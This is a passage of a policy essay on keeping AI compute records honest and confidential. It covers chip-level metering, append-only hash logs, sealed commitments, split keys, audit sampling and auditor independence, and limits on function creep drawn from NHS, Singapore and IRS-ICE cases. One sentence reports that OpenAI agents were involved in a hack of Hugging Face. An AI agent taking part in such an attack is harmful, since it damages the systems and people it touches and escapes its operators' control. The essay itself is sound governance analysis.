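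The checker should choose chip-hours at random instead of entries, because one entry may cover a very large run. In the example, 10 million of the 72 million hours are false, so each hour chosen has about a 14% chance of being false, and twenty choices have about a 95% chance of including at least one false hour. The company must hand over its log before the checker chooses. Otherwise, it could fix only the parts it expects the checker to examine.

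Repeating even a small sample of a run can take a lot of computing. If a run used 10,000 chips and saved a snapshot every hour, repeating the segment between two snapshots would take 10,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 500 similar chips would need at least 20 hours to repeat one segment and about 17 days to repeat twenty.

Both sides also have to trust the cluster, because the checker needs the company's code, data and weights, which are worth far more to a thief than the usage log. Scher and Thiergart call this requirement "a tall order" between rival states. It would be easier for a national custodian to meet, since it could put a sealed cluster with no outside connection inside the company's own building and take away only a match or a mismatch for each segment. This would also help with checking inference, because repeating a customer's job requires the customer's messages, which auditors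 should not read.

Repeated runs don't always give identical results, so the checker must allow some difference, which a dishonest company may try to exploit. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem that a company might design code and data specifically to pass a partial re-run. A match is therefore good evidence against careless labelling, but weaker evidence against deliberate mislabelling by a company that has prepared for the test.

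### Chips that sign their own records

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose measuring compute at the chip itself. They would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going into and out of the chip. The second processor would use a secret key to sign its records digitally. Anyone can check such a signature, but only someone with the key can produce one. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase the key and could no longer sign anything.

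These processors could also combine their records, so that a company could prove it trained a model with fewer than a stated number of FLOP without revealing the exact number. That would settle most disputes about utilisation, because the devices would count operations directly. To show what the operations were for, the devices would also have to compare the code with a declared job.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. A cheaper option would use the counters already built into chips such as the H100. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest company, because software can access the counters and chip designers intended them for finding faults.

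The table combines Ansari's ratings with the assessments of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it can confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' usage and billing records | Hours per customer at one provider | Usable now, but leaves out chips that developers own |
| Chip counts and cameras | Capacity of a known site | Usable now, but takes many inspectors |
| Power meters | Roughly how busy a site was | Usable now, but can't identify the work |
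| Staff interviews and whistleblower schemes | Anything the staff know | Needs little preparation, but depends on people speaking up |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a job matches its description | Needs development and a trusted cluster |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs development |
| Chips that meter and sign their own use | How many operations the chips performed | 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread widely |

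Most of this research concerns treaties, where a government might use all its resources to cheat. A custodian that deals with companies under one country's law can use less elaborate checks, because it can enter buildings, question employees and rely on penalties for false statements. Scher and Thiergart stress that this kind of access can often replace missing technology. Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, since no equipment can make tampering impossible. A national custodian could therefore start with the first four methods in the table, which would probably expose a large discrepancy in hours but might miss a skilfully mislabelled job. Regulators have not yet gone that far. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

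### A log that the custodian cannot quietly rewrite

Even if the records are true, outsiders need a way to check what the custodian did with them, so the custodian should log every request, refusal and release. But a custodian that broke the rule could later delete the entry or change its date. An append-only log makes this much harder, because the custodian can add entries but can't remove or change them unnoticed.

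Such a log relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. A common version has 64 characters, however long the file is. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The custodian arranges the hashes in a tree. With four entries, whose hashes are h1 to h4, it calculates:

h12 = hash(h1, h2)

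h34 = hash(h3, h4)

root = hash(h12, h34)

The custodian signs the root and publishes it with the date. If the regulator later wants proof that the log contains entry 3, which the regulator already holds, the custodian sends h4 and h12. The regulator hashes its copy of entry 3 to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12, and compares the result with the published root. If anyone has altered the entry, the two will differ.

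Checking one entry in a log of four takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of a million entries takes about 20. When the log grows, the root changes, and the custodian publishes another short proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one.

Certificate Transparency is a public system for logging the certificates that identify genuine websites. RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes how outsiders can catch a faulty log. The log's operator issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the log includes the certificate. Failure to provide that proof is evidence that the log isn't working correctly. A custodian could similarly give a signed receipt to the regulator with each file and to the company with each notice. The custodian would then have trouble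 deleting a release without both of them noticing.

A dishonest custodian might still show one root to the companies and a different one to the public. To prevent this, custodians should have to publish each root in several places they don't control, and the people who hold receipts should compare the published roots.

The tree's efficiency matters little for the releases, since a checker could read all of the few dozen entries made each year. It matters more for the usage logs, which may contain many millions of entries. A provider could publish a root for its usage log every day. If the custodian later released an entry from March, the regulator could use a few dozen hashes to confirm that the provider had recorded it that month, without seeing any other customer's entries. This would stop a provider from rewriting its log after an incident, but it would not detect an entry that was false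 from the start.

### Sealing a decision and opening it later

The model rule lets an overseer delay notice to a company for up to 90 days. During that time, the public log has to show that a decision exists without revealing whom it concerns. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for the same problem in US courts.

American judges can order technology companies to hand over a user's data, and they often seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out. Google alone received 27,850 requests for user data from US law enforcement in 2016. The seals are meant to be temporary, but courts forget to lift many of them. Officials can also abuse the system. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for allegedly forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

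In the system that Frankle and colleagues propose, a judge publishes a commitment to each order, which works like a sealed envelope. A simple version is:

commitment = hash(order, random number)

Nobody can read the order from the commitment, and the judge can't later swap in a different order, because the hash would no longer match. The random number hashed with the order is essential for compute records because so few companies train the largest models. Without it, a rival could hash a standard decision with each company's name and see which result matched the commitment.

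Adapted to compute records, the procedure would run as follows.

1. The overseer approves a release and publishes a commitment to the decision, with the date by which the custodian must open it.
2. The custodian sends the records to the regulator. It publishes a commitment to the file and a proof that the file fits the decision.
3. The regulator publishes a commitment to what it received.
4. On the opening date, the custodian gives the company the decision, the file and the random numbers. The company recalculates all three commitments and compares them with the published ones.

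The proof in step 2 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the court system, a law enforcement agency could prove that the email address in its data request matches the one in a judge's order, while keeping the address secret. A custodian could likewise prove that the account in the file matches the one in the decision, and that the dates fall within the permitted three days. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches some order from the past month.

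Because the log shows each commitment's opening date, anyone can see when one is overdue and ask why. This helps if the custodian forgets to notify a company, as courts forget about records they have sealed.

Publishing a commitment can itself reveal information. Frankle and colleagues point out that in an area with little crime, a criminal group might change its behaviour on learning that a local judge had approved any surveillance at all. The largest AI developers are an even smaller group, and a new commitment the day after an incident would make all of them wonder whether it concerned them. To avoid this, the custodian could publish the same number of commitments every week, adding blank ones when there are too few real ones.

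### Splitting the key

Logs and commitments reveal a bad release only after it has happened, but a split key can prevent one person acting alone from releasing the records. The custodian encrypts the records and divides the key between several people, so that a minimum number of them have to agree before anyone can read the records.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people using simple geometry. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The custodian picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The release officer receives the point (1, 10), the overseer receives (2, 13), and a trustee receives (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one share isn't enough to recover the key. Real systems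 use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

The custodian has to choose how many of the three people holding shares of the key must agree to open the records. Requiring all three gives each of them a veto, and losing a single share makes the records unreadable. Requiring only two lets the custodian open the records when one person is unavailable or has lost a share, but it also lets any two people who collude open them. Two out of three seems the better choice for compute records, provided that the three work for different organisations. The AI companies could choose the trustee, since they have the most to lose from an improper release.

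Each customer should have a separate key for each short period, so that unlocking one account's records in an emergency does not unlock every customer's. The monthly search for large training runs complicates this, because the custodian's software has to read every customer's hours. The custodian could leave each customer's hours readable under a code and encrypt only the names and job details. The software could then find a customer above 28 million hours, and the key holders would decide whether to reveal who it was.

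Splitting the key to a file uses established methods. Several researchers have proposed a similar but far less mature idea, that large training runs should start only after a number of governments approve them cryptographically. Ansari rates this idea as speculative because no prototype exists.

Frankle and colleagues also use split secrets to add up figures that nobody wants to reveal. Each judge divides a figure, such as the number of orders they issued against Google, into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts, whose computers jointly calculate the national total. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. If compute providers used the same identifier for each customer, they could use this method to total a customer's hours across all providers, which would expose a customer that had split a job among them.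 The published total would still need an output check.

### How many releases to inspect

A checker still has to open some files and compare them with the rule. If the custodian makes many releases, the checker can inspect a random sample. The chance of finding at least one breach is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of releases that break the rule)^number of checks

If 1% of releases break the rule, an outsider who checks 299 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^299) of finding at least one breach. For the same chance, they would need 59 checks if 5% of releases break the rule, and 2,995 if 0.1% do. If 299 checks find no breach, breaches probably make up less than 1% of releases, but there may still be some.

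These figures assume that the checker recognises every breach. A checker who notices only half of them would need 598 checks to reach the same 95%. A breach is easy to recognise when the custodian has sent thirty days of entries instead of three, but much harder when the evidence behind a decision was slightly too weak.

The formula also assumes a large number of releases. A compute custodian might send a regulator only 40 files in a year. If one of them broke the rule, checking 20 would give a 50% chance of finding it, and checking 38 would give a 95% chance. It makes more sense to check all 40, which would take one person about four months at two working days per file.

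Sampling suits researchers' results better, since they could number in the thousands. The checker should draw the sample, and only after the custodian has published the root of its log, so that the custodian can't prepare the chosen files. The checker should also examine refusals, because a custodian that depended on AI companies for money might break the rule by withholding records, and inspecting releases wouldn't reveal that.

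### What the cryptography leaves open

Valid proofs show only that one document matches another, so they can't establish that a release was justified. Suppose an officer at the regulator wants to see a company's records for a bad reason and writes a plausible statement about an unreported training run. If the release officer and the overseer believe it, they can publish their commitments on time, combine their shares of the key and release exactly the four permitted fields, and every proof will be valid. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and judge whether the evidence available at the time supported the decision. A good checker would read some of the approvals before seeing the outcome, because a search that happened to find something can look better justified than it was.

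Logs also can't record information that leaves outside the system, such as when an officer photographs a screen or describes a file to someone. A log of who opened each file still shortens the list of suspects after a leak.

The custodian and the regulator could also agree to keep a whole release off the log. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match real events. They think their design would expose many lies, because each participant can see part of what the others do and would look negligent if it kept quiet. That check fails if the agency and the company collude, so Frankle and colleagues say the judge should ask for the matching log entries when the agency brings the data to court.

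That remedy would work for a compute regulator that used the records as evidence, but not for one that used them only as a lead and then built its case from other sources. A release rule could partly fix this by requiring the regulator to state, in a confidential file for each case, where its first suspicion came from. The checker could compare these files with the log. Staff who knew of an unrecorded release would also need a safe way to report it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower schemes as simple and well tested, but say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

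### Who should do the checking

Different people should check the usage logs and the releases. The log checker needs to understand AI training and will see companies' secrets, but may have a conflict of interest if they hope for more work from those companies. Checking releases requires knowledge of the law and reveals whom the regulator suspects. To avoid a conflict of interest, the person doing it must not depend on the custodian or the regulator.

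California has begun to regulate who may do the technical kind of work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors more broadly. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that nobody may conduct a "covered" audit without registering from that date. The public will be able to report misconduct by an auditor through the register's website, according to CalMatters.

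SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the application requirements and selection criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028, but sets no date for approving the first one. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The verifier must not depend on the company operationally or be controlled by it. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

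No company has to hire an approved auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. An early version gave companies a strong incentive to take part, because a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed that provision, and an audit now counts only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Removing it was probably wise, because companies would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, but they now have less reason to hire one at all.

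Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires major developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The law should create paying work for auditors, who could then build the skills a compute custodian needs.

Neither of California's laws clearly covers these checks. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's compute log might qualify if state law required the log. An audit of a custodian's releases probably would not, because the custodian runs no model. A release rule would have to set its own standard for the custodian's auditor, though it could borrow SB 813's tests of independence.

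The rules for log checkers should be stricter about money than SB 813's ban on payment by result, which would not stop a checker from relying on the company for its budget and tools. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, which involved OpenAI's own agents, used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits, and Stan reports that the inquiry ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may well have reached the right conclusions, but it relied on OpenAI in both ways. The industry could instead pay a fixed levy into a fund, which a body independent of the companies could use to appoint a new log checker every few years.

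A public body could check the logs too. Stan also reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Singer and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as a system in which companies manage their own risks and government bodies verify what they claim, but conclude that the state still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate. Few public bodies can match the salaries of AI companies, so a government might have to share specialists with private auditors.

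A national audit office or a data protection authority looks like the best candidate to check the releases. It knows how to examine confidential files, has legal powers to demand them, and doesn't sell services to the organisations it inspects. It should report to the legislature rather than to the government department that runs the regulator, which would have an interest in a favourable result. It would also need one or two engineers to test the hashes and proofs. Companies could check part of the work themselves by recalculating the commitments that concern them, and they have a strong incentive to do it carefully.

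## How do permitted uses expand, and what limits the expansion?

Purpose expansion, which critics often call function creep, is the use of records beyond the purposes they were collected for. An audit of releases may miss it, because every release can still follow the rule after officials start reading that rule more broadly or a new law changes it. Purpose expansion tends to happen in one of five ways.

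| Route | What happens | How it could happen to compute records |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The wording stays the same, but officials read it more broadly | A regulator decides that "AI safety" includes enforcing export controls |
| New recipient | Someone else gets access, often for the same stated purpose | The regulator hires a contractor that also works for an AI company |
| Joined data | Someone links the records to other datasets and learns more than either contains | Analysts combine usage logs with staff lists to see what each research team is doing |
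| Routine exception | Officials use a narrow exception for large numbers of cases | The regulator requests emergency releases every week |
| Overriding law | A different law gives someone the power to demand the records | A tax office uses its general powers to obtain the logs |

Adding a new recipient can look like ordinary administration. In June 2026 the National Data Guardian (2026), who scrutinises the use of patients' data in England, asked NHS England to clear up an inconsistency about who could access its national data platform. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request* (2026) reported three engineers from the software company Palantir with administrative access to one part of the platform, and 33 from various suppliers with more limited access. NHS England calls this common practice and says it still controls the data. It may be right about control, since engineers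 who maintain a system don't decide how to use the records. But an administrator can often read them, so a release rule for compute records should list contractors among the recipients.

### Pandemic records and the Foresight model

In April 2020 a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of GPs supported an unusually broad collection of GP records. Every practice in England would send the NHS its patients' coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and vaccinations, for planning and research on COVID-19. Patients could opt out through their practice. NHS England (2026) promises in its notice to patients that it will consult both bodies on every request for access.

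These records later helped to train Foresight, an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the records of about 57 million people, with names and other direct identifiers removed. They worked under an existing agreement for a programme called COVID-IMPACT-UK. According to NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025), the programme studied how COVID-19 and other health conditions affect each other. That wording could cover research on the connection between COVID-19 and almost any illness, but it is much harder to apply to a model for predicting heart attacks and hospital admissions in general.

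The most detailed account comes from a critic, the campaign group medConfidential. Its complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), alleges that the programme had joined 49 datasets. It also alleges that a board at HDR UK, the health data institute, approved Foresight without the reviews NHS England had promised, and that more than 100 other projects took the same route. NHS England's public register listed the programme but not Foresight.

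NHS England replied that a group representing GPs had reviewed the agreement, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). Both accounts could be true. According to medConfidential, the group considered the agreement in 2020 and 2021, and work on Foresight began in 2023. If so, the GPs' representatives reviewed the programme but not the AI project that joined it later.

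The doctors' committee objected after HDR UK publicised the model in May 2025, about two years after the work began. It asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. NHS England had paused the project by 5 June. The minutes for that date in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) record that its data protection officer was reviewing the case. NHS England had also barred new projects under the agreement and was sending the last few projects to its advisory group. According to medConfidential, the advisory group declined to support most of them.

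A professional body therefore stopped the project without the involvement of a court or regulator. What followed is less clear. According to medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026), NHS England merely asked HDR UK whether the project had served only pandemic purposes and accepted the answer. A limited search in December 2026 found no published result from the review or from the ICO. The ICO's disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records only that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

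NHS England defended the project mainly on security. Approved researchers had worked inside its secure system, and staff checked any results before they left. But the doctors also complained about purpose. The RCGP (2025) said it wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". Under the Five Safes, the project could have met the standards for people, setting, data and outputs and still lacked a valid approval.

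A model trained on restricted records also has to be controlled. In July 2025, medConfidential understood that the model was in a locked folder inside NHS England's system, and complained that the project had not assessed whether it contained personal data. Deleting the GP records would not remove what the model had learned from them. A compute custodian that let researchers train models on its logs should treat each model as an output that staff must check before release and delete when the project ends.

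### Widening the rules in public

OpenSAFELY, which runs researchers' code where the GP records are already stored, also began as a COVID-only service. In June 2025 the health secretary published directions that widened its purposes, before anyone had used it for the new purposes. Gray lists the purposes as research, clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance, not restricted to COVID-19. Projects for planning, commissioning or public health need separate agreement from the health department, NHS England and the doctors' committee. From February 2026, researchers could apply to study other conditions, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news*.

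The doctors' organisations and medConfidential had supported OpenSAFELY, so the change met much less resistance than Foresight did. The process probably helped, but so did the design, because OpenSAFELY's users never see a patient's record. The two cases therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to openness.

One reasonable objection is that the health secretary, who widened the service, can also extend the pilot and so controls when it expires. Another is that approval may become more routine. In April 2026 the advisory group broadly supported a standing "precedent" for OpenSAFELY applications, which NHS England proposed to test first on six of them (NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026)). A precedent would presumably let standard applications through with less individual review. That would save time, but someone would have to check that unusual projects did not pass as standard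 ones.

NHS England both decides which projects to approve and charges £25,000 per project. That sum is trivial for an organisation of its size, but a small compute custodian that depended on such fees would have a financial incentive to approve new uses. It could avoid that incentive by charging for every application, whether or not it is approved.

The government widened the use of the pandemic collection in early 2026. Under new directions, NHS England may share the GP records with approved studies if participants have consented to health research, or if a relative or other consultee has advised that the participant would want to take part. UK Biobank is one of the intended recipients. By then the collection was almost six years old, and NHS England was still adding to it every month.

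medConfidential objects that this breaks the promise under which GPs supplied the data. It says many practices' websites still display the pandemic-only promise, because the government told GPs that they needed to take no action. It also expects the change to damage trust in the next pandemic. Participants' consent is a strong reply as far as their own interests go, although some of them joined UK Biobank about 20 years ago and may not have this collection in mind. It does less to answer the doctors, who agreed to an emergency measure. And a patient who checks the practice's website may still get the wrong answer, even though NHS England published a correct notice elsewhere. The later sale listings for UK Biobank data gave the objectors another reason to worry about the recipient.

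### Police access to contact-tracing data in Singapore

Singapore's government launched a contact-tracing app called TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals to record which other phones had been nearby. The government assured people that it would use the data only for contact tracing. But the Criminal Procedure Code already let the police demand data for criminal investigations, and no law exempted the app's data.

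The conflict became public on 4 January 2021, more than nine months after the launch, when a minister confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question that the police could obtain the data. The government changed the app's privacy statement. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, said he had not had the Code in mind when he gave his earlier assurance. He also disclosed that the police had used the data in a murder investigation.

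Parliament passed a law about four weeks later, on 2 February. It overrode the Code for contact-tracing data and let the police use them only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Anyone who misused the data risked a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison or both. The law took away most of the police's power over the data but gave legal backing to an exception that the original assurance had ruled out. The exception was tied to the contact-tracing programme, and the government had to delete the data once it no longer needed them for the pandemic.

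The power in this case had existed all along, so nobody had to reinterpret anything. A custodian of compute records could make the same mistake by promising companies confidentiality without checking which agencies can already demand business records. The law that creates the custodian should state which of those powers no longer apply.

### Tax addresses and immigration enforcement in the United States

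After the Watergate scandal, in which the White House tried to harass people on its "enemies list", the US Congress made tax records confidential in 1976. One exception covers criminal investigations that don't concern tax. The head of an agency must send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a written request that gives the person's name and address, the law under which the agency is investigating and specific reasons for the request. The IRS may then give information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in that case, who may use it for nothing else.

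In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries signed an agreement on using this exception to obtain addresses for immigration enforcement. The acting head of the IRS resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made three requests that year, according to the judge in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

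| Request | People covered | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 700,000 with deportation orders | The IRS refused |
| Mid-June | More than 7 million, ICE's "full alien population" | The IRS refused, partly because ICE gave no specific reasons and no promise to use the data only for criminal cases |
| 27 June | About 1.28 million, addresses only | The IRS sent 47,289 addresses on 7 August |

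An ICE official had explained that the main aim of the second request was to "enrich" the agency's data with recent addresses. A different person applied the same law to the third request. The official who had overseen the second refusal told colleagues to send nothing until he approved. Treasury officials then directed the IRS to ask someone else, who approved the third request the same day.

The IRS used software to match ICE's list against its own records. For 42,695 (90.3%) of the addresses it sent to ICE, it matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). ICE only had to put a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*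 quotes the district judge's remark that "Don't Care 12345" would have worked.

ICE also identified one employee as personally engaged in all of the roughly 1.28 million cases. Spending one minute on each would have taken that employee more than ten years of full-time work.

Advocacy groups were already suing the IRS over its data sharing when it sent the addresses. The courts have since ruled as follows.

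| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | District court, Washington | Barred the IRS from sharing more data with ICE under the exception unless it strictly met the legal conditions |
| 5 February 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE and its parent department from viewing or using what they had received |
| 24 February 2026 | Appeals court, Washington | Declined to block the agreement itself, in a separate case |
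| 8 September 2026 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the November order |

The two appeal rulings are compatible. In February the judges considered the agreement as written and found that the law probably lets the IRS disclose addresses when it receives a complete request. In September a panel considered what the IRS had done and found that the procedure probably broke the law, because ICE did not have to supply an address and the IRS did not limit disclosure to people working on each case. All these rulings are preliminary.

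The government has also appealed against the Massachusetts order, relying on the February ruling (Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). At a hearing on 7 October, the judges suggested that the government's reading could expose almost anyone's tax returns (Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). A limited search in December 2026 found no decision.

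The first order came 106 days after the IRS sent the addresses, and the order against using them came after 182 days. The worst flaw also took about six months to emerge. In February 2026, after a newspaper had reported it, the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests had lacked a usable address. It estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses it had disclosed, or up to about 2,400 people.

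The government's one good argument is that the exception doesn't limit how many people a request can cover, and in February the appeals court refused to read such a limit into it. Congress did not forbid a request for more than a million people, though it may never have imagined one. An exception in a release rule for compute records should therefore state how many customers one request can cover. The emergency clause in the model rule does this by allowing only a single account.

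### Fixing the purpose in law

A statutory bar on other uses is the most valuable of the safeguards, although it did not stop the IRS from disclosing addresses from tax records. The IRS broke conditions that had been in force for almost 50 years, despite civil and criminal penalties for wilful disclosure. But because Congress had written specific conditions, judges could compare the IRS's procedure with them and stop it. Singapore's assurance could not be enforced in this way until parliament turned it into law. England's pandemic data collection had a legal basis, but its purposes were so broad that people could dispute which uses they covered.

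The restriction should list the permitted uses rather than the forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every use that should be forbidden. It should also bind whoever receives the records. ICE wasn't a party to the first US case that produced an order, so it took a second lawsuit to stop the agency from using the addresses.

If only the legislature can add a purpose, a government has to argue for the change in public and win a vote. The 1976 law took that decision away from the executive, so officials who wanted the addresses had to rely on an existing exception. In England, by contrast, the health secretary could widen the uses of GP data by issuing a direction. A legislature is slower, and it may approve a bad change if the government has a comfortable majority. It still seems the right body to approve new purposes for compute records, and an overseer could approve small changes such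 as a new conversion factor for chips.

The rule also needs to protect the person who applies it. Treasury officials bypassed IRS staff who had resisted two requests. A compute custodian could appoint its release officer for a fixed term and require the officer to record every refusal. If anyone transferred a pending request to another official, the custodian would have to give the overseer a written reason before releasing anything.

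### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date makes someone reconsider a rule, but it works poorly if the person who benefits can renew it alone. Renewal should require a vote, or at least the agreement of someone who gains nothing from the records.

Expiry also achieves little if the records survive. NHS England has no fixed date for deleting its pandemic GP data, which it keeps for as long as it considers necessary. If it had deleted them when the emergency passed, researchers could not have used them for Foresight and the health secretary could not have redirected them in 2026. Deletion is the only safeguard that works against all five routes, because neither reinterpretation nor a new law can restore a deleted record.

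Deleting records also has the greatest drawback of these limits, since old records may have legitimate uses. An investigator might need to know who trained a model that caused harm years later. The custodian could compromise by keeping individual entries for three years and only monthly totals per customer after that. The three-year period is a judgement. The totals would still be sensitive, but they would not identify employees, files or the dates of particular jobs.

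### Registers, notice and the right to sue

A public register should list each use instead of each agreement. NHS England's register contained an entry for COVID-IMPACT-UK, but a reader would not have learned from it that researchers were training an AI model. An append-only log would not have helped, because nobody needed to alter the entry. For compute records, each entry should state the clause that permits the use, the purpose in plain words and the number of customers affected. Readers would then notice if a clause meant for single investigations was being used for a hundred companies.

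Notice should come before a new use starts. Doctors learned about Foresight after researchers had trained it, and Singaporeans learned about police access after the police had used it. A compute custodian could give companies and the public 90 days' notice of any proposed new use.

When secrecy matters, notice can go to a court or an overseer. The November order requires the IRS to notify the court before making further disclosures, which it can do under seal. The appeals court judges thought this reasonable because unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy" (quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*).

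A right to sue helps enforce the other safeguards, and the US case would probably have ended differently without it. But the lawsuit took months to produce an order, and some of the early argument was about whether the groups could sue and whether courts could review the agreement. The law creating a custodian should settle this by letting affected companies, their customers and their employees sue both the custodian and the recipient. Customers and employees need their own right because a company that depends on government contracts may prefer to keep quiet.

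AI companies can afford long lawsuits, which could obstruct legitimate enforcement. A challenge to a new purpose should therefore suspend only the releases for that purpose, while releases under the original rule continue.

People also protect themselves in ways that no safeguard controls. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, one of the groups suing the IRS, reported that interest in its free help for low-income taxpayers had fallen significantly. Companies that distrusted a compute custodian might record less about each job or move work to providers outside the scheme.

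### When is expansion justified?

Never allowing new uses of records could also do harm. GP records that help doctors understand COVID-19 can help them understand cancer, and collecting them again for that purpose would cost money and create another copy to protect. Even medConfidential accepts that researchers could have built Foresight safely through the agreed process.

Similar cases will arise with compute records. Suppose a custodian holds usage logs to find unreported training runs, and an engineer notices that they also show when someone is using a customer's stolen access key. Few customers would object to a warning. But if the rule permits only the original use, the custodian should ask for the rule to be changed instead of treating theft detection as "AI safety".

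A useful test is whether officials could have stated the new purpose openly when they first asked for the records. Companies would probably have agreed to warnings about stolen keys. They would have been much less likely to agree to tax checks, so adding those later would take advantage of an agreement they made on other terms. The test is imperfect because companies might also have refused something the public badly needs, such as tracing a model attacking hospitals. In that case the legislature may be right to overrule them, but it should do so through a separate rule with its own trigger, recipients and end date.

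Old records need more protection from new uses than future records do, because companies can take a new purpose into account before they start a future job. The custodian should open old records to a new purpose only with the company's consent, or when the legislature finds that the need is serious and that new records would come too late. England's 2026 directions partly follow this approach, because they rely on patients' consent to research but not on the agreement of the GPs who supplied the data.

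### Later statutes and court orders

A custodian can't lawfully refuse a valid order. NHS England has a legal duty to follow the health secretary's directions, so it could not have kept the pandemic promise once the secretary changed the rules. A founding law can override older powers, as Singapore's did, but in most systems a later legislature can repeal it. Only a constitutional right could prevent this, and constitutions generally protect companies' usage figures much less than private messages.

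An independent custodian can still insist on every condition in the law. The two refusals by IRS staff were correct, and a custodian whose officers the government could not replace might have refused the third request too. An independent custodian can also appeal an order, ask a court to narrow a broad one, tell the affected companies unless the law forbids it, and publish how many orders it receives. These steps would not override a clear statute, but they would make it harder to expand permitted uses quietly.

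Splitting the decryption key offers limited protection, because a court can order every keyholder within its reach to cooperate. Placing one keyholder abroad would slow a demand, but it would also involve a second government with its own powers and might block a legitimate investigation. Companies could reserve the right to stop contributing if the purpose changes, but that would protect only future records, and only where contributing is voluntary.

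The most dependable defence against expanded use is to hold less data, because a custodian can't hand over customers' messages that it never collected or entries that it deleted on schedule. It has to set that schedule in advance, since deleting records after an order arrives could be a crime. When it decides how long to keep each field, it should assume that a future government may obtain any data it still holds.
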